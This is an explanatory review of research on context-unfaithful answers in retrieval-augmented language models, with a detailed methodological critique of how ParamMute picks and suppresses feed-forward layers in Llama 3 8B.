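# Feed-forward neurons and context-unfaithful answers in retrieval-augmented language models

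## Background: context, memory and the feed-forward layer

A retrieval-augmented language model answers questions using documents that a search system finds and adds to its prompt. It can draw on both these documents and what it memorised in training. The two usually agree, but when they conflict, the model sometimes gives the memorised answer instead of the one in the documents. Several research groups have tried to find the parts of the network responsible for this.

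*Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering* (Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. The question is who the US fought in World War 1. The prompt includes a real passage about the US declaring war on Germany on April 6, 1917, but with "Germany" replaced by "Taiwan". The model still answers "Germany".

The passage here is the *context*, the retrieved text that the model is supposed to answer from. *Parametric memory* is what the model can recall from its weights without any context. A simple way to test it is to ask the question without the passage, and the model's reply is the *closed-book answer*. A *knowledge conflict* occurs when the context and parametric memory lead to different answers, as with Taiwan and Germany. An *unfaithful answer* is one that contradicts or disregards the context.

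Whether an answer is faithful to the prompt is separate from whether it is true. "Germany" is unfaithful to that prompt but correct. An unfaithful answer can also be wrong, as when a prompt warns that a library function no longer exists and the model uses it anyway because it existed when training ended. A similar example motivates *That's Deprecated!* (Bae, Churchwell and colleagues, 2025), which defines a model's parametric knowledge as its response to the question alone, whether or not that response is correct. A more faithful system is only as accurate as its documents. *ParamMute* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the main case discussed below, uses a benchmark built around accurate documents and mistaken memories, so the faithful answer there is also true, whereas in the Taiwan test it is false.

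The swap of one name for another is called *entity substitution*, and *Desiderata for the Context Use of Question Answering Systems* (2024) describes it as the most popular way to test for knowledge conflicts. In Longpre and colleagues' version, a program picks out questions whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or place, and replaces every occurrence of that answer in the passage, usually with a random answer of the same type from the same dataset. The group kept only the questions that their model had answered correctly from the untouched passage. They then counted how often, on the altered passage, the model gave the original answer (a share $p_o$), the substitute ($p_s$), or something else. Their summary figure is the memorization ratio:

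$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

If 20 answers in 100 are the original, 50 are the substitute and 30 are neither, the ratio is 20/70, or about 29%. This excludes the 30, although such answers can also be unfaithful. When Longpre and colleagues examined 40 answers of this kind, nearly half were inventions that appeared nowhere in the passage.

The group trained a T5 model (an older text-generating transformer) on Natural Questions, a standard question-answering dataset. The ratio was 29.5% on questions from the training set and 1.5% on questions whose answers never occurred there. The second figure may be low because the model had no memory of those answers to conflict with the passage. The ratio on training-set questions rose with model size, from under 15% at 60 million parameters to at least 50% at 11 billion.

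All tests of this type have two limitations. First, substitution damages some passages. Human graders found 84% of the substituted answers grammatical in the passage, against 98% of the originals, so some of the apparent reliance on memory may be a reaction to broken text. Second, the result depends heavily on how much of the evidence changes. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022), a model with several passages to read gave the original answer to 67% of the Natural Questions items when a quarter of the passages carried the substitute, and to none when all of them did. Bae and colleagues found a similar spread across topics. Their Llama 3 models mostly relied on memory for capital cities and mostly followed the context for Olympic gold medallists. A rate of unfaithful answers therefore depends on the test as well as the model, and is hard to apply to another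 setting.

### Inside one layer

A transformer splits its text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the *residual stream*. It starts as the token's embedding, and each layer adds to it twice, once from attention and once from the *feed-forward network*, or FFN, which many papers call the MLP. Leaving out normalisation, one layer does this to the vector $r$ at a given position:

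$$r' = r + \mathrm{Attn}(r, \text{earlier positions}), \qquad r'' = r' + \mathrm{FFN}(r')$$

Attention moves information between positions, while the FFN transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, an output matrix turns a position's vector into a score, or logit, for every word in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities.

When the model must name a country, the word "Taiwan" is many positions back in the passage, and only attention can bring it forward. The FFN's weights could supply "Germany" without drawing on the passage for that word, given a vector that already encodes the US, a war and 1917. This is roughly the intuition behind blaming FFNs for unfaithful answers, but it is a bit too simple. The FFN's input includes whatever attention has just delivered, so the same FFN could just as well strengthen "Taiwan". Attention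 also has trained weights, and nothing in the architecture stops them from storing facts.

The better-developed argument for the FFN as a store of memory comes from Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*. FFNs hold about two thirds of a transformer's parameters, in two matrices. Geva and colleagues treat the rows of one matrix as keys $k_i$ and the rows of the other as values $v_i$. Each pair is a *neuron*: an input pattern it responds to and an output vector it adds. The FFN's output is a weighted sum (bias terms aside),

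$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = f(x \cdot k_i)$$

where $f$ is in the simplest case ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The coefficient $m_i$ is the neuron's activation.

A toy FFN with three neurons shows how this works. In the example, the residual stream has two coordinates, the first of which raises the score of "Germany" and the second the score of "Taiwan". After attention, the stream is $x = (1, 2)$, so "Taiwan" is ahead.

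| Neuron | Key | $x \cdot k$ | Activation | Output vector | Adds to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| B | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | (0.1, 0.2) | (0.3, 0.6) |
| C | (1, −1) | −1 | 0 | (0, 4) | (0, 0) |

The sum is (2.3, 0.6), which moves the stream to (3.3, 2.6) and puts "Germany" ahead. Neuron B is the most active, but it adds only 0.3 to the score of "Germany", while neuron A adds 2. In general, a neuron's direct contribution to a word's score is its activation times the dot product of its output vector with that word's vector in the output matrix. A strongly active neuron therefore adds little to the score if its output vector is short or points elsewhere. The number of active neurons is even less informative about the answer. If A's output vector were (0, 1), the layer would favour "Taiwan" with the same two neurons out of three active. This limitation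 matters for ParamMute because its measure, the activation ratio, is a count of this type.

Geva and colleagues tested the key-value interpretation on a 16-layer model. They sampled 160 keys and had graduate students examine the 25 training snippets that activated each key most. The students found at least one recognisable pattern for every key. One key responded to text ending in "substitutes", and another to passages about television shows. The evidence on values is weaker. When the researchers treated each value as a word prediction, its top word matched the next word of the snippet that most activated the corresponding key about 3.5% of the time in the upper layers, compared with 0.0004% by chance, and almost never in the lower ten layers.

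A layer's output usually depends on many neurons. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from the top word of every neuron in it. Later researchers looked for "knowledge neurons" tied to particular facts. Based on these figures, such a neuron would normally be one of hundreds contributing to the layer's output.

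### Gated neurons

Current models mostly use a different FFN. *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among those with SwiGLU, a gated design in which each neuron has two input vectors in place of one key. Its activation is a product:

$$m = \mathrm{Swish}(x \cdot w_{\text{gate}}) \times (x \cdot w_{\text{in}}), \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(g) = \frac{g}{1 + e^{-g}}$$

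Swish stays close to $g$ when $g$ is large and positive, and dips slightly below zero when $g$ is negative. The other factor can take either sign, so a gated neuron can add its output vector in one context and subtract it in another, as Gerstner and Schütze (2025) point out in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*.

Whether a gated neuron counts as active depends on the measure used. Suppose one neuron has a gate input of 2 and a linear input of −1.5. Swish gives 1.76 and the product is −2.64, so the neuron has a large effect even though its activation is negative. Suppose a second neuron has inputs of −1 and −2. Swish gives −0.27 and the product is +0.54, so the activation is positive even though the gate value is negative. A count of positive gates would include only the first neuron, a count of positive products would include only the second,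 and a measure of absolute size would rank the first above the second.

Another problem with counting positive products is that two networks that compute the same function can have different numbers of "positive" neurons. Gerstner and Schütze note that reversing the signs of both a neuron's linear input vector and its output vector leaves its behaviour unchanged; but the reversal flips the sign of the product. Counting positive gates avoids this problem but ignores the product's other factor. Huang and colleagues write the FFN in its ungated form and call a neuron activated when its coefficient exceeds zero. But the model in their pilot study, Llama 3 8B Instruct, is gated, so the formula alone doesn't show whether to count positive gates or positive products.

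Counting neurons only as active or inactive also ignores how strongly each one is active. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) reports that suppressing large positive gate values in trained SwiGLU models worsened the models' performance, so the size of a positive gate value evidently matters to what the network computes.

### The logit lens

Several of the later experiments need to know which word a model favours partway through its layers. The *logit lens* gets at this by applying the output matrix, normally reserved for the last layer, to the residual stream at an earlier one:

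$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h) = \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h)\, W_U$$

In the toy example (without the normalisation step), the lens gives "Taiwan" 73% before the FFN and "Germany" 67% after it. One would conclude that this FFN had overturned the context's answer, and researchers draw much the same kind of conclusion from experiments on real models.

The formula assumes that intermediate vectors are in the right format for the output matrix, but early in the network they often aren't. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) got no interpretable predictions from the lens before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the lens's top word was often the input token. The lens also systematically favoured some vocabulary items. This bias was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers of GPT-Neo, compared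 with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of a small and a large Pythia model. Their tuned lens, which applies a learned correction for each layer before the output matrix, reduced the bias considerably.

*PatchLens* (2026) points out that the lens shows what information is present at a layer, which may differ from what the model uses. Later layers can overwrite the leading word, and they may rely on information that never appears as a leading word. The lens is more reliable in the middle-to-deep layers that ParamMute singles out than in the early ones, but how much more reliable varies from model to model.

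### Differences, correlations and interventions

Huang and colleagues present three kinds of evidence about the same layers: a difference between groups of answers, a correlation, and an intervention. Most of the other work uses at least one of these.

To measure a difference between groups, we average some quantity over the unfaithful answers and over the faithful ones, then compare the averages. In an invented example, 12% of a layer's neurons are active in unfaithful answers and 10% in faithful ones. The quantity varies with the label, but we can't tell why from this comparison. The two groups contain different questions, about more and less famous things, with longer and shorter answers, and any of these differences could affect the average.

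A correlation with a yes-or-no label adds less than one might think, because it is the same difference in other units. If $M_1$ and $M_0$ are the two group means, $s$ the standard deviation over all answers and $p$ the share that are unfaithful, Pearson's coefficient is

$$r = \frac{M_1 - M_0}{s}\sqrt{p(1-p)}$$

If the 2-point gap above comes with a standard deviation of 5 points and groups of equal size, $r$ is 0.2, and the label accounts for 4% of the variation. The correlation is useful because it shows that the gap is small compared with the spread. But a paper that reports both the gap and the correlation is reporting one finding in two ways, and with thousands of answers even a very small $r$ will pass a significance test.

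Correlations are stronger evidence when they hold on new material, and often they don't. Bae and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the residual stream to tell whether an answer came from memory or from the context. The classifiers did well on the kind of task they were trained on. But when those trained on question answering were tested on code, they mostly scored around 50%, which is chance, with a peak of 80.65% in the 8-billion-parameter model.

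An intervention means changing something inside the network and running it again. The most relevant form here is *suppression*, which scales a component's activation or output towards zero. If suppressing a layer makes "Germany" less probable, the layer's output affected that answer, which a correlation alone cannot show. Suppression helps test whether a component is necessary for a behaviour. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) distinguishes such tests from tests of sufficiency, which typically copy a component's activation from one run into another.

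How the experimenter intervenes also affects the result. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), setting activations to zero typically puts a network into states unlike those seen in training, so some of the damage may come from the unfamiliar state rather than the loss of the component's normal function. Substituting average activations, or activations from other inputs, disrupts the network less. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the choice of metric and corruption method could change which components looked important.

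Showing that a layer drives *unfaithful* answers in particular requires more than a drop in the probability of "Germany", since damage to almost any layer will make many answers less probable. "Taiwan" should also become more probable relative to "Germany", and the same amount of suppression should have less effect in other layers. *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), which studies a vision model, proposes a stricter control that compares each effect with that of an arbitrary disturbance of the same size at the same place. The paper also cites a result by Hase and colleagues that the layer where causal tracing locates a fact does not predict which layer is best to edit. Similarly, a layer could be a good place to reduce unfaithful answers even if the memorised answer is not stored there.

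## ParamMute: which layers are more active in unfaithful answers

ParamMute (Huang et al., NeurIPS 2025 main conference track) begins with a pilot study on Llama 3 8B Instruct. The researchers divided a large set of the model's answers into faithful and unfaithful ones, then counted how many feed-forward neurons were active in each layer while the model processed them. Some middle-to-deep layers had more active neurons for the unfaithful answers, so the researchers chose those layers to suppress later in the paper.

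### How an answer gets its label

The answers come from CoFaithfulQA, a benchmark that Huang and colleagues built from six existing question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, SQuAD, HotpotQA, NewsQA, TriviaQA and SearchQA. Each question comes with a passage to answer from, which the benchmark treats as correct.

Huang and colleagues first asked the model each question five times without the passage. If at least three replies agreed, they took the shared reply as the closed-book answer, meaning what the model had in memory. GPT-4o and GLM-4-plus then judged whether this answer conflicted with the passage. Answers that conflicted went into the unfaithful group, and those that agreed went into the faithful group. The judgements matched those of human annotators 90.4% of the time.

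The three-out-of-five rule removes most guesses. An answer that the model gives 80% of the time has a 94% chance of passing, while one it gives 30% of the time has a 16% chance. But a model can repeat an answer it hasn't memorised. The NewsQA questions are about particular news articles, and some make little sense without the article. Asked how many people were injured in an unnamed accident, a model might give the same plausible number three times, and the rule would treat that number as parametric memory.

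About 32,000 items have labels, and 4,419 of these (14%) are unfaithful. One table in the paper lists 572 unfaithful items from Natural Questions, and another lists 1,409. Only 1,409 fits the total of 4,419, so 572 is probably an error. If 1,409 is correct, almost a third of the unfaithful items come from Natural Questions.

The judges' 9.6% disagreement with human annotators could matter more than it seems to, because the groups are so unequal in size. If the judges mislabel a tenth of the unfaithful group, most of that group is still labeled correctly. But if they mislabel a tenth of all answers, in both directions, about 3,000 of the 4,419 "unfaithful" answers would really agree with their passages. Such errors would normally shrink a real difference between the groups rather than create one, unless the judges made more mistakes on some kinds of answer, such as long ones.

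### Counting active neurons

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, and the FFN in each has 14,336 neurons. Let $m_i^l(t)$ be the activation of neuron $i$ in layer $l$ at answer token $t$. The *activation ratio* at that token is the share of the layer's neurons with an activation above zero:

$$R^l(t) = \frac{1}{14336}\sum_{i=1}^{14336} \mathbf{1}\left[m_i^l(t) > 0\right]$$

For an answer $a$ with $T$ tokens, Huang and colleagues average this over the tokens. They then average over all the answers in the unfaithful group $U$ and the faithful group $F$, and subtract:

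$$R^l(a) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} R^l(t), \qquad \Delta R^l = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{a \in U} R^l(a) - \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{a \in F} R^l(a)$$

$\Delta R^l$ is the *activation gap* of layer $l$. ParamMute ranks the layers by this gap and calls the FFNs in the top $N$ layers "unfaithfulness-associated FFNs", or UA-FFNs.

Here is the calculation for one layer with invented counts and a single answer in each group:

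| Answer | Token | Active neurons | Activation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful | 1 | 5,000 | 34.9% |
| Unfaithful | 2 | 4,600 | 32.1% |
| Unfaithful | 3 | 4,800 | 33.5% |
| Faithful | 1 | 4,500 | 31.4% |
| Faithful | 2 | 4,700 | 32.8% |

The unfaithful answer averages 33.5% and the faithful one 32.1%. The gap is 1.4 percentage points, or 200 neurons per token.

This gap does not depend on which neurons were active. Two answers could each activate 4,800 neurons with none in common, since the layer has room for both sets, and the gap would be zero. So a layer could contain neurons that respond only to unfaithful answers and still rank last. A high-ranking layer might have no such neurons, only slightly higher activity throughout. Because ParamMute selects whole layers, choosing the layer in the example for its 200 extra neurons also means choosing the roughly 4,600 that are active in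 the faithful answer.

The gap also doesn't depend on how strongly the neurons fire. Suppose the 200 extra neurons each have an activation of 0.01, while one other neuron drops from 5 to 1. If all the output vectors have the same length, the extra neurons add at most 2 units to the residual stream, while the other neuron's contribution shrinks by 4. The layer's output may well be smaller even though 200 more neurons are active.

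Llama 3's neurons are gated, so the count could be of positive gates or of positive products, and the choice could overturn the ranking of layers. Gerstner and Schütze's sign reversal does not change a layer's behaviour. But if it were applied to every neuron in a layer and positive products were counted, an activation ratio of 34% would become 66%, and a gap of +1.4 points would become −1.4. The layer at the top of the ranking would then fall to the bottom.

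Nothing in training favours one sign convention over the other, so gaps in positive products should be positive or negative more or less at random. If the group had counted positive products, a consistently positive gap across neighbouring layers and several models would be surprising, which is some reason to think that they counted positive gates. Even then, the uncounted neurons aren't inactive, since almost no neurons in models like Llama 3 output exactly zero.

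The ratio may also measure activity at the wrong positions. A transformer predicts each token from the position before it, so if the model is about to answer "Germany", the FFN activity that helps it choose that word occurs at the last position of the prompt. The activity at the position of "Germany" itself helps predict the next token. An average over the positions of the answer tokens would therefore leave out the first and most important prediction, and for a one-token answer it would leave out all the activity that led to the answer. Shifting the positions back by one fixes this, but the group defines the ratio only as an average over answer tokens, so it is unclear whether they did so.

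### Where the gap is, and how large

In the paper's appendix, Huang and colleagues place the gap between 60% and 85% of the way through the network. In their code repository's README, as of June 2025, they give 70% to 90%. For a model with 32 layers, the first range runs from about layer 19 to layer 27 and the second from about layer 22 to layer 29, so they overlap from about layer 22 to layer 27. The difference matters because a method that suppresses particular layers needs an exact list.

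In its appendix, ParamMute also repeats the study on single datasets and on two larger models, Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B. The general pattern is the same, so it is evidently not specific to one model. The Qwen result is more informative than the Llama-3-70B result because a different company trained Qwen on different data.

Selecting the top $N$ layers always produces $N$ layers, even if none of them differ meaningfully. The high-ranking layers are close together, which is better evidence than the ranking itself because noise alone would be less likely to produce a cluster. But neighbouring layers receive nearly the same residual stream, so anything that raises activity in layer 24 will probably also raise it in layer 25. A difference in the topics or lengths of the answers could therefore produce a cluster as easily as a difference in faithfulness.

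Huang and colleagues also calculate, for each layer, the Pearson correlation between the activation ratio and the unfaithfulness label. They give the coefficients only in a figure and not in the text. With 14% of the items unfaithful, the conversion from gap to correlation is

$$r \approx 0.345 \times \frac{\Delta R^l}{s}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the activation ratio over all answers. If $s$ were 5 percentage points, the 1.4-point gap in the table above would give an $r$ of about 0.10, and the label would account for 1% of the variation in the layer's activity.

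Statistical significance is not very informative here, because with 32,000 items a correlation of only 0.011 reaches $p = 0.05$. That corresponds to a gap of 0.03 standard deviations, or about 23 active neurons out of 14,336 if the standard deviation is again 5 points. Correcting for testing 32 layers raises the required correlation only to about 0.018.

The coefficients are also hard to compare between datasets, because the factor of 0.345 depends on the share of unfaithful items. If the two groups were equal in size, the factor would be 0.5, and the same gap with the same spread would produce a correlation 45% higher. The gap in standard deviations is a better figure for comparing datasets.

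### What the comparison is between

Huang and colleagues label an item unfaithful when the model's closed-book majority answer contradicts the passage. The model gave that answer without seeing the passage, so the label doesn't mean that the model disregarded it, although the name "unfaithful" suggests this. Suppose the model answers without the passage that a museum opened in 1975, and the passage gives 1977. The item is labelled unfaithful even if the model correctly answers "1977" when given the passage.

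With accurate passages, there are three main cases:

| Closed-book answer | Answer once the model has the passage | Group in CoFaithfulQA |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the passage | The same answer | Faithful |
| Contradicts the passage | The passage's answer | Unfaithful |
| Contradicts the passage | The closed-book answer | Unfaithful |

Comparing the second row with the third would show which layers are more active when a model ignores a document, because memory and context conflict in both rows and the only difference is whether the model followed its memory or the context. But CoFaithfulQA puts these two rows in the same group and compares them with the first, so the groups differ in whether the model's memory was right.

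How much this damages the inference depends on the prompt that the group used while recording activations, and the paper doesn't state it.

If the prompt contained only the question, the study does not directly test how the model uses documents. Both groups then consist of answers recalled from memory, some right and some wrong. A layer that stores facts would presumably be used for both, so it should be about equally active in each. Higher activity in the wrong answers would need another explanation. For example, the model may be less certain of them, or they may involve more obscure people and places.

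If the prompt contained the passage as well, the ParamMute interpretation is more plausible. The model would have read that the museum opened in 1977, and the researchers would have recorded its activity on "1975". In the faithful group, the recorded answer usually appears in the passage, so attention can supply it. In the unfaithful group it usually doesn't, so the answer has to come from the weights. If FFNs store the model's memory, they would probably be more active in the unfaithful group.

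Even then, a simpler account would explain the gap equally well. The layers may be more active whenever the model processes a word that the passage has given it no reason to expect. An easy test is to replace "1975" with "1962", which neither the passage nor the model's memory supports. If the gap stays just as large, it comes from unexpected words rather than memory, but if it shrinks, the case for memory becomes much stronger.

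The README has an example of the behaviour the method is meant to correct. Huang and colleagues give the model an invented news article in which Joe Biden becomes the 45th President in January 2017, and ask who the 45th President is. Llama 3 8B Instruct answers "Donald Trump, not Joe Biden" and goes on to correct the article. Their modified model answers "Joe Biden". The original model's reply is unfaithful because it contradicts the article. But its memory was right and the document was wrong, a combination that CoFaithfulQA deliberately excludes. With an accurate passage, "Donald Trump" would have been one of the faithful answers in the pilot study, for which the layers in question were less active on average.

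The selected layers may still play a part in ignoring documents. When documents are accurate, ignoring them does harm only on questions where the model's memory is wrong. Some of the 4,419 unfaithful items must also belong to the third row of the table, unless Llama 3 always follows the passage. Splitting those items by what the model answers with the passage in its prompt would provide the missing comparison without new data.

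### Differences between the datasets

The mix of datasets may also contribute to the gap, because the six differ greatly in how many of their items are unfaithful. SearchQA, which pairs quiz-show clues with search-engine snippets, supplies 44% of the faithful group. Natural Questions, which is made from real Google queries, supplies nearly a third of the unfaithful group. Comparing faithful with unfaithful answers therefore partly means comparing quiz answers with answers to search queries.

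Pooling datasets can create an activation gap between faithful and unfaithful answers even when there is none within each dataset. In an invented example, two datasets have 1,000 items each. In the first, 100 answers are unfaithful and every answer activates 20% of the neurons in some layer. In the second, 500 are unfaithful and every answer activates 22%. After pooling, the faithful answers average 20.7% and the unfaithful ones 21.7%, because most of the unfaithful answers come from the dataset with higher activation.

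This would be most likely in the deeper layers. *Exploring Activation Patterns of Parameters in Language Models* finds that inputs from different domains engage a model's parameters in less similar patterns in deep layers than in shallow ones. It uses a gradient-based measure of each parameter's effect rather than a count of active neurons, so its results don't apply directly here. Still, if neuron activity also varies more by domain in deeper layers, two groups with different mixes of datasets should differ more there too. An effect of subject matter would then explain the gap's location in the deeper layers about as well as an effect of memory.

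The single-dataset repetitions answer this worry, because Huang and colleagues still find a gap within one dataset, where the mix of sources can't create it. It isn't entirely clear which datasets they used, since one figure is labelled SQuAD in one place and TriviaQA in another. The difference matters because annotators wrote the SQuAD questions while looking at a paragraph, whereas trivia enthusiasts wrote the TriviaQA questions without the documents. But the figure shows only one source in either case, so I don't see how the mix of six sources could explain the gap.

 

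Repeating the comparison does not remove differences between the questions within a dataset. Models tend to be right about famous things and wrong about obscure ones, so the unfaithful group probably contains rarer names. Rare names often split into more tokens, and the later tokens are easy to predict from the earlier ones, which changes what the average over tokens measures. The model may also have been less sure of its wrong answers, with more of them passing the closed-book test on three matching replies and fewer on five. Any of these differences could raise or lower activity in a layer. They would appear in every dataset and probably in every model, so the repetitions on Qwen and the larger Llama would reproduce them along with any real effect.

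To test most of these alternative explanations, one could pair each unfaithful answer with a faithful one from the same dataset, with the same answer type, number of tokens and number of matching replies out of five, and then recalculate the activation gap in each layer. If the same layers still had the largest gaps, those explanations would be much less likely.

### An earlier way of choosing the layers

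The first version of the paper, from February 2025, was titled PIP-KAG, and the instructions in the June 2025 README still follow its procedure. Huang and colleagues tell users to plot a "neuron inhibition ratio" for each layer, choose a cut-off by looking at the plot, and then prune the FFNs of the selected layers. These steps do not use the activation gap between faithful and unfaithful answers, although in the README's introduction they describe the layers as disproportionately active in unfaithful generation.

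The README doesn't define the inhibition ratio. The name suggests a measure of how much the passage reduces a layer's activity, which would mean running each question with and without its passage. An advantage over the activation gap is that the question would be the same in both runs, so the fame of its subject and the mix of datasets would cancel out. But adding a passage also makes the prompt longer and changes its style, and a layer might become less active for either reason. The ratio also wouldn't be specific to unfaithful answers, because a passage could reduce a layer's activity just as much when the model follows it as when the model ignores it.

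Someone who follows the README may therefore prune layers based on different evidence from the published paper's. The two methods could still select the same layers, which would support ParamMute because the two comparisons have mostly different weaknesses.

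## ParamMute: what happens when those layers are suppressed

A difference in activity can't show that a layer affects the answer, so Huang and colleagues also intervened on the layers they had selected in Llama 3 8B Instruct. In one test, they gradually reduced the selected FFNs' activity and measured the probabilities of faithful and unfaithful answers. In another, they switched off eight FFNs and counted how often the model gave the passage's answer.

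### Turning the layers down

The intervention multiplies every activation in a selected FFN by the same number, λ. Since the FFN's output is a weighted sum, this scales the whole output:

$$\mathrm{FFN}_\lambda(x) = \sum_i \lambda\, m_i v_i = \lambda\,\mathrm{FFN}(x)$$

At λ = 1 the model is unchanged. At 0.5 the FFN adds half its usual vector to the residual stream, and at 0 it adds nothing, but the attention in the same layer still works. The group tried λ values of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1 and 1.25.

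The outcome measure is the negative log-likelihood, or loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to an answer. A probability of 1% is a loss of 4.6. The average loss on the unfaithful answers rises steadily as λ falls to zero, from roughly 5.0 to 5.6. A rise of 0.6 would leave an answer with 55% of its original probability. So the selected layers contribute to the unfaithful answers. But switching off several FFNs will make almost any answer less probable, and the important question is whether unfaithful answers lose more probability than others.

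The faithful answers are the control for this, but the paper's appendix has two "Results" passages that contradict each other. According to one, the loss on faithful answers falls as λ falls, so suppression may even help the model use its context. According to the other, the loss rises mildly, so the layers contribute little when the model relies on the context. One passage is probably left over from an earlier draft, but the wording doesn't show which. Huang and colleagues don't mention the test on their conference poster.

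The choice matters a good deal. Here are three possible outcomes, with invented losses at λ = 1 and λ = 0:

| What happens to faithful answers | Unfaithful loss | Faithful loss | Extra rise for unfaithful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss falls | 5.0 → 5.6 | 4.0 → 3.8 | 0.8 |
| Loss rises mildly | 5.0 → 5.6 | 4.0 → 4.2 | 0.4 |
| Loss rises as much | 5.0 → 5.6 | 4.0 → 4.6 | 0 |

If the loss on faithful answers falls, general damage is a poor explanation, because damage shouldn't make correct answers more probable. If it rises by 0.2, general damage could account for a third of the effect on unfaithful answers. If it rises by 0.6, the results show no sign of an effect specific to unfaithfulness.

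The λ = 1.25 setting helps distinguish a specific effect of these layers from general damage to the network. Amplifying the layers, like suppressing them, puts the network into an unusual state, so general damage should raise the loss in both cases. ParamMute reports in its appendix that amplification instead lowered the loss on unfaithful answers and moderately raised the loss on faithful ones, as expected if these layers favour memorised answers. This result appears only in the passage where the faithful loss falls as λ falls, so it is only as reliable as that passage.

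Even a clear difference between the groups might not be specific to the selected layers. If the prompt included the passage, both the passage and the model's memory supported a faithful answer, while only memory supported an unfaithful one. Faithful answers should therefore survive most kinds of damage to the model better. Scaling a different set of FFNs by the same amounts would show whether the selected layers are special, but the λ test has no such comparison.

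ParamMute concludes that "over-activation" of the selected layers drives unfaithful answers. The experiment doesn't quite test this, because setting λ to zero silences the whole layer, not just the small excess of activity in unfaithful answers. One could test over-activation by lowering the layer's activity only to the level found in faithful answers and checking whether the answer changes.

### Counting answers from the context and from memory

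Lowering the probability of the memorised answer is useful only if the model gives the passage's answer instead. ParamMute's main scores measure this more directly. *Context recall* (ConR) is the share of questions on which the model's reply matches the passage's answer, and *memory recall* (MemR) is the share on which it matches the closed-book answer. Longpre and colleagues' *memorization ratio* (MR) is here MemR divided by the sum of ConR and MemR.

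Suppose a model answers ten questions, seven with the passage's answer, one from memory and two with something else. ConR is 70%, MemR is 10% and MR is 12.5%. If the model is then damaged so badly that it gives the passage's answer three times and nonsense seven times, MemR and MR both fall to zero. The model would look perfectly faithful to anyone who ignored the drop in ConR to 30%.

These scores cover only the unfaithful group of CoFaithfulQA, where memory and passage conflict. According to the appendix's counts for the six datasets, that group has 8,155 items, a quarter of all labelled items. (The total of 4,419, or 14%, given earlier is wrong because it counts the labelled items from Natural Questions alone, including the faithful ones.) Since the scores leave out the faithful group, they can't show whether suppression makes the model miss any questions on which its memory and the passage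 agreed. The λ test was meant to cover those questions.

MemR also depends on how stable the model's memory is, measured by how many of its five closed-book replies to a question agree. As more replies agreed, MemR rose and ConR fell. When no two agreed, MemR was only 3%. The researchers plausibly take this as a sign that models follow memory more when they are confident of it. But part of the pattern comes from the measure itself, because a model that gives an answer only once in five attempts without a passage is unlikely to repeat it when given one, whatever it relies on.

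### The full method

ParamMute sets λ to zero in the eight FFNs with the largest activation gaps and then fine-tunes the model with those FFNs off. These eight are a quarter of Llama 3 8B's FFNs and hold about 1.4 billion parameters, or 18% of the model.

The fine-tuning has two losses. For a question $q$ with passage $c$ and correct answer $y^*$, the first is the ordinary loss for answering from the passage:

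$$L_{\mathrm{KAT}} = -\log P(y^* \mid q, c)$$

KAT stands for knowledge-augmented training. The other loss, knowledge preference optimization, compares the same answer's probability with and without the passage:

$$L_{\mathrm{KPO}} = \max\left(0,\; \gamma - \log P(y^* \mid q, c) + \log P(y^* \mid q)\right)$$

This loss is zero once the passage makes the answer more probable by a factor of at least $e^\gamma$. γ rises from 1 to 5 during training, so the required factor grows from 2.7 to 148. If the model gives "1977" a probability of 60% with the passage and 10% without it, the factor is 6, so the loss is zero at the start of training but 3.2 by the end. The model can reduce it by making "1977" more probable with the passage or less probable without it.

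The preference loss penalises the model for being able to give the correct answer without the passage. It rewards dependence on the passage in general, including on questions where memory and passage never conflicted. Oddly, the model's wrong memory doesn't appear in this loss. If the model remembers 1975, neither loss directly penalises "1975".

The total loss is $\alpha L_{\mathrm{KAT}} + \beta L_{\mathrm{KPO}}$, with both weights set to 0.5, though other weightings made little difference. Training ran for 2,100 steps of 32 examples each and used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. The 32,580 training examples come from the training sets of the same six datasets that make up CoFaithfulQA, so a model can improve on the benchmark partly by adapting to these datasets' questions and short answers.

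### Suppression and training separately

The group also tested suppression without the training, and the training without suppression. The last two columns here are calculated from the average scores, so they are approximate:

| Version | ConR (%) | MemR (%) | MR (%) | Neither answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 63.37 | 10.89 | 14.7 | 25.7 |
| Suppression only | 68.57 | 6.32 | 8.4 | 25.1 |
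| Training only | 69.47 | 7.01 | 9.2 | 23.5 |
| Both | 69.54 | 6.18 | 8.2 | 24.3 |

Suppression alone lowers MemR by 4.57 points and raises ConR by 5.20, while the share of other answers hardly changes. If the eight FFNs had been necessary for answering questions in general, that share should have risen. The result suggests that suppressing them mostly replaced memorised answers with answers from the passage, and it supports ParamMute better than anything in the λ test.

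The two gains overlap almost completely, though. If the gains were independent, suppression and training together would raise ConR by 11.30 points and lower MemR by 8.45. They actually raise ConR by 6.17 points and lower MemR by 4.71. After the training, adding suppression raises ConR by only 0.07 points and lowers MemR by 0.83.

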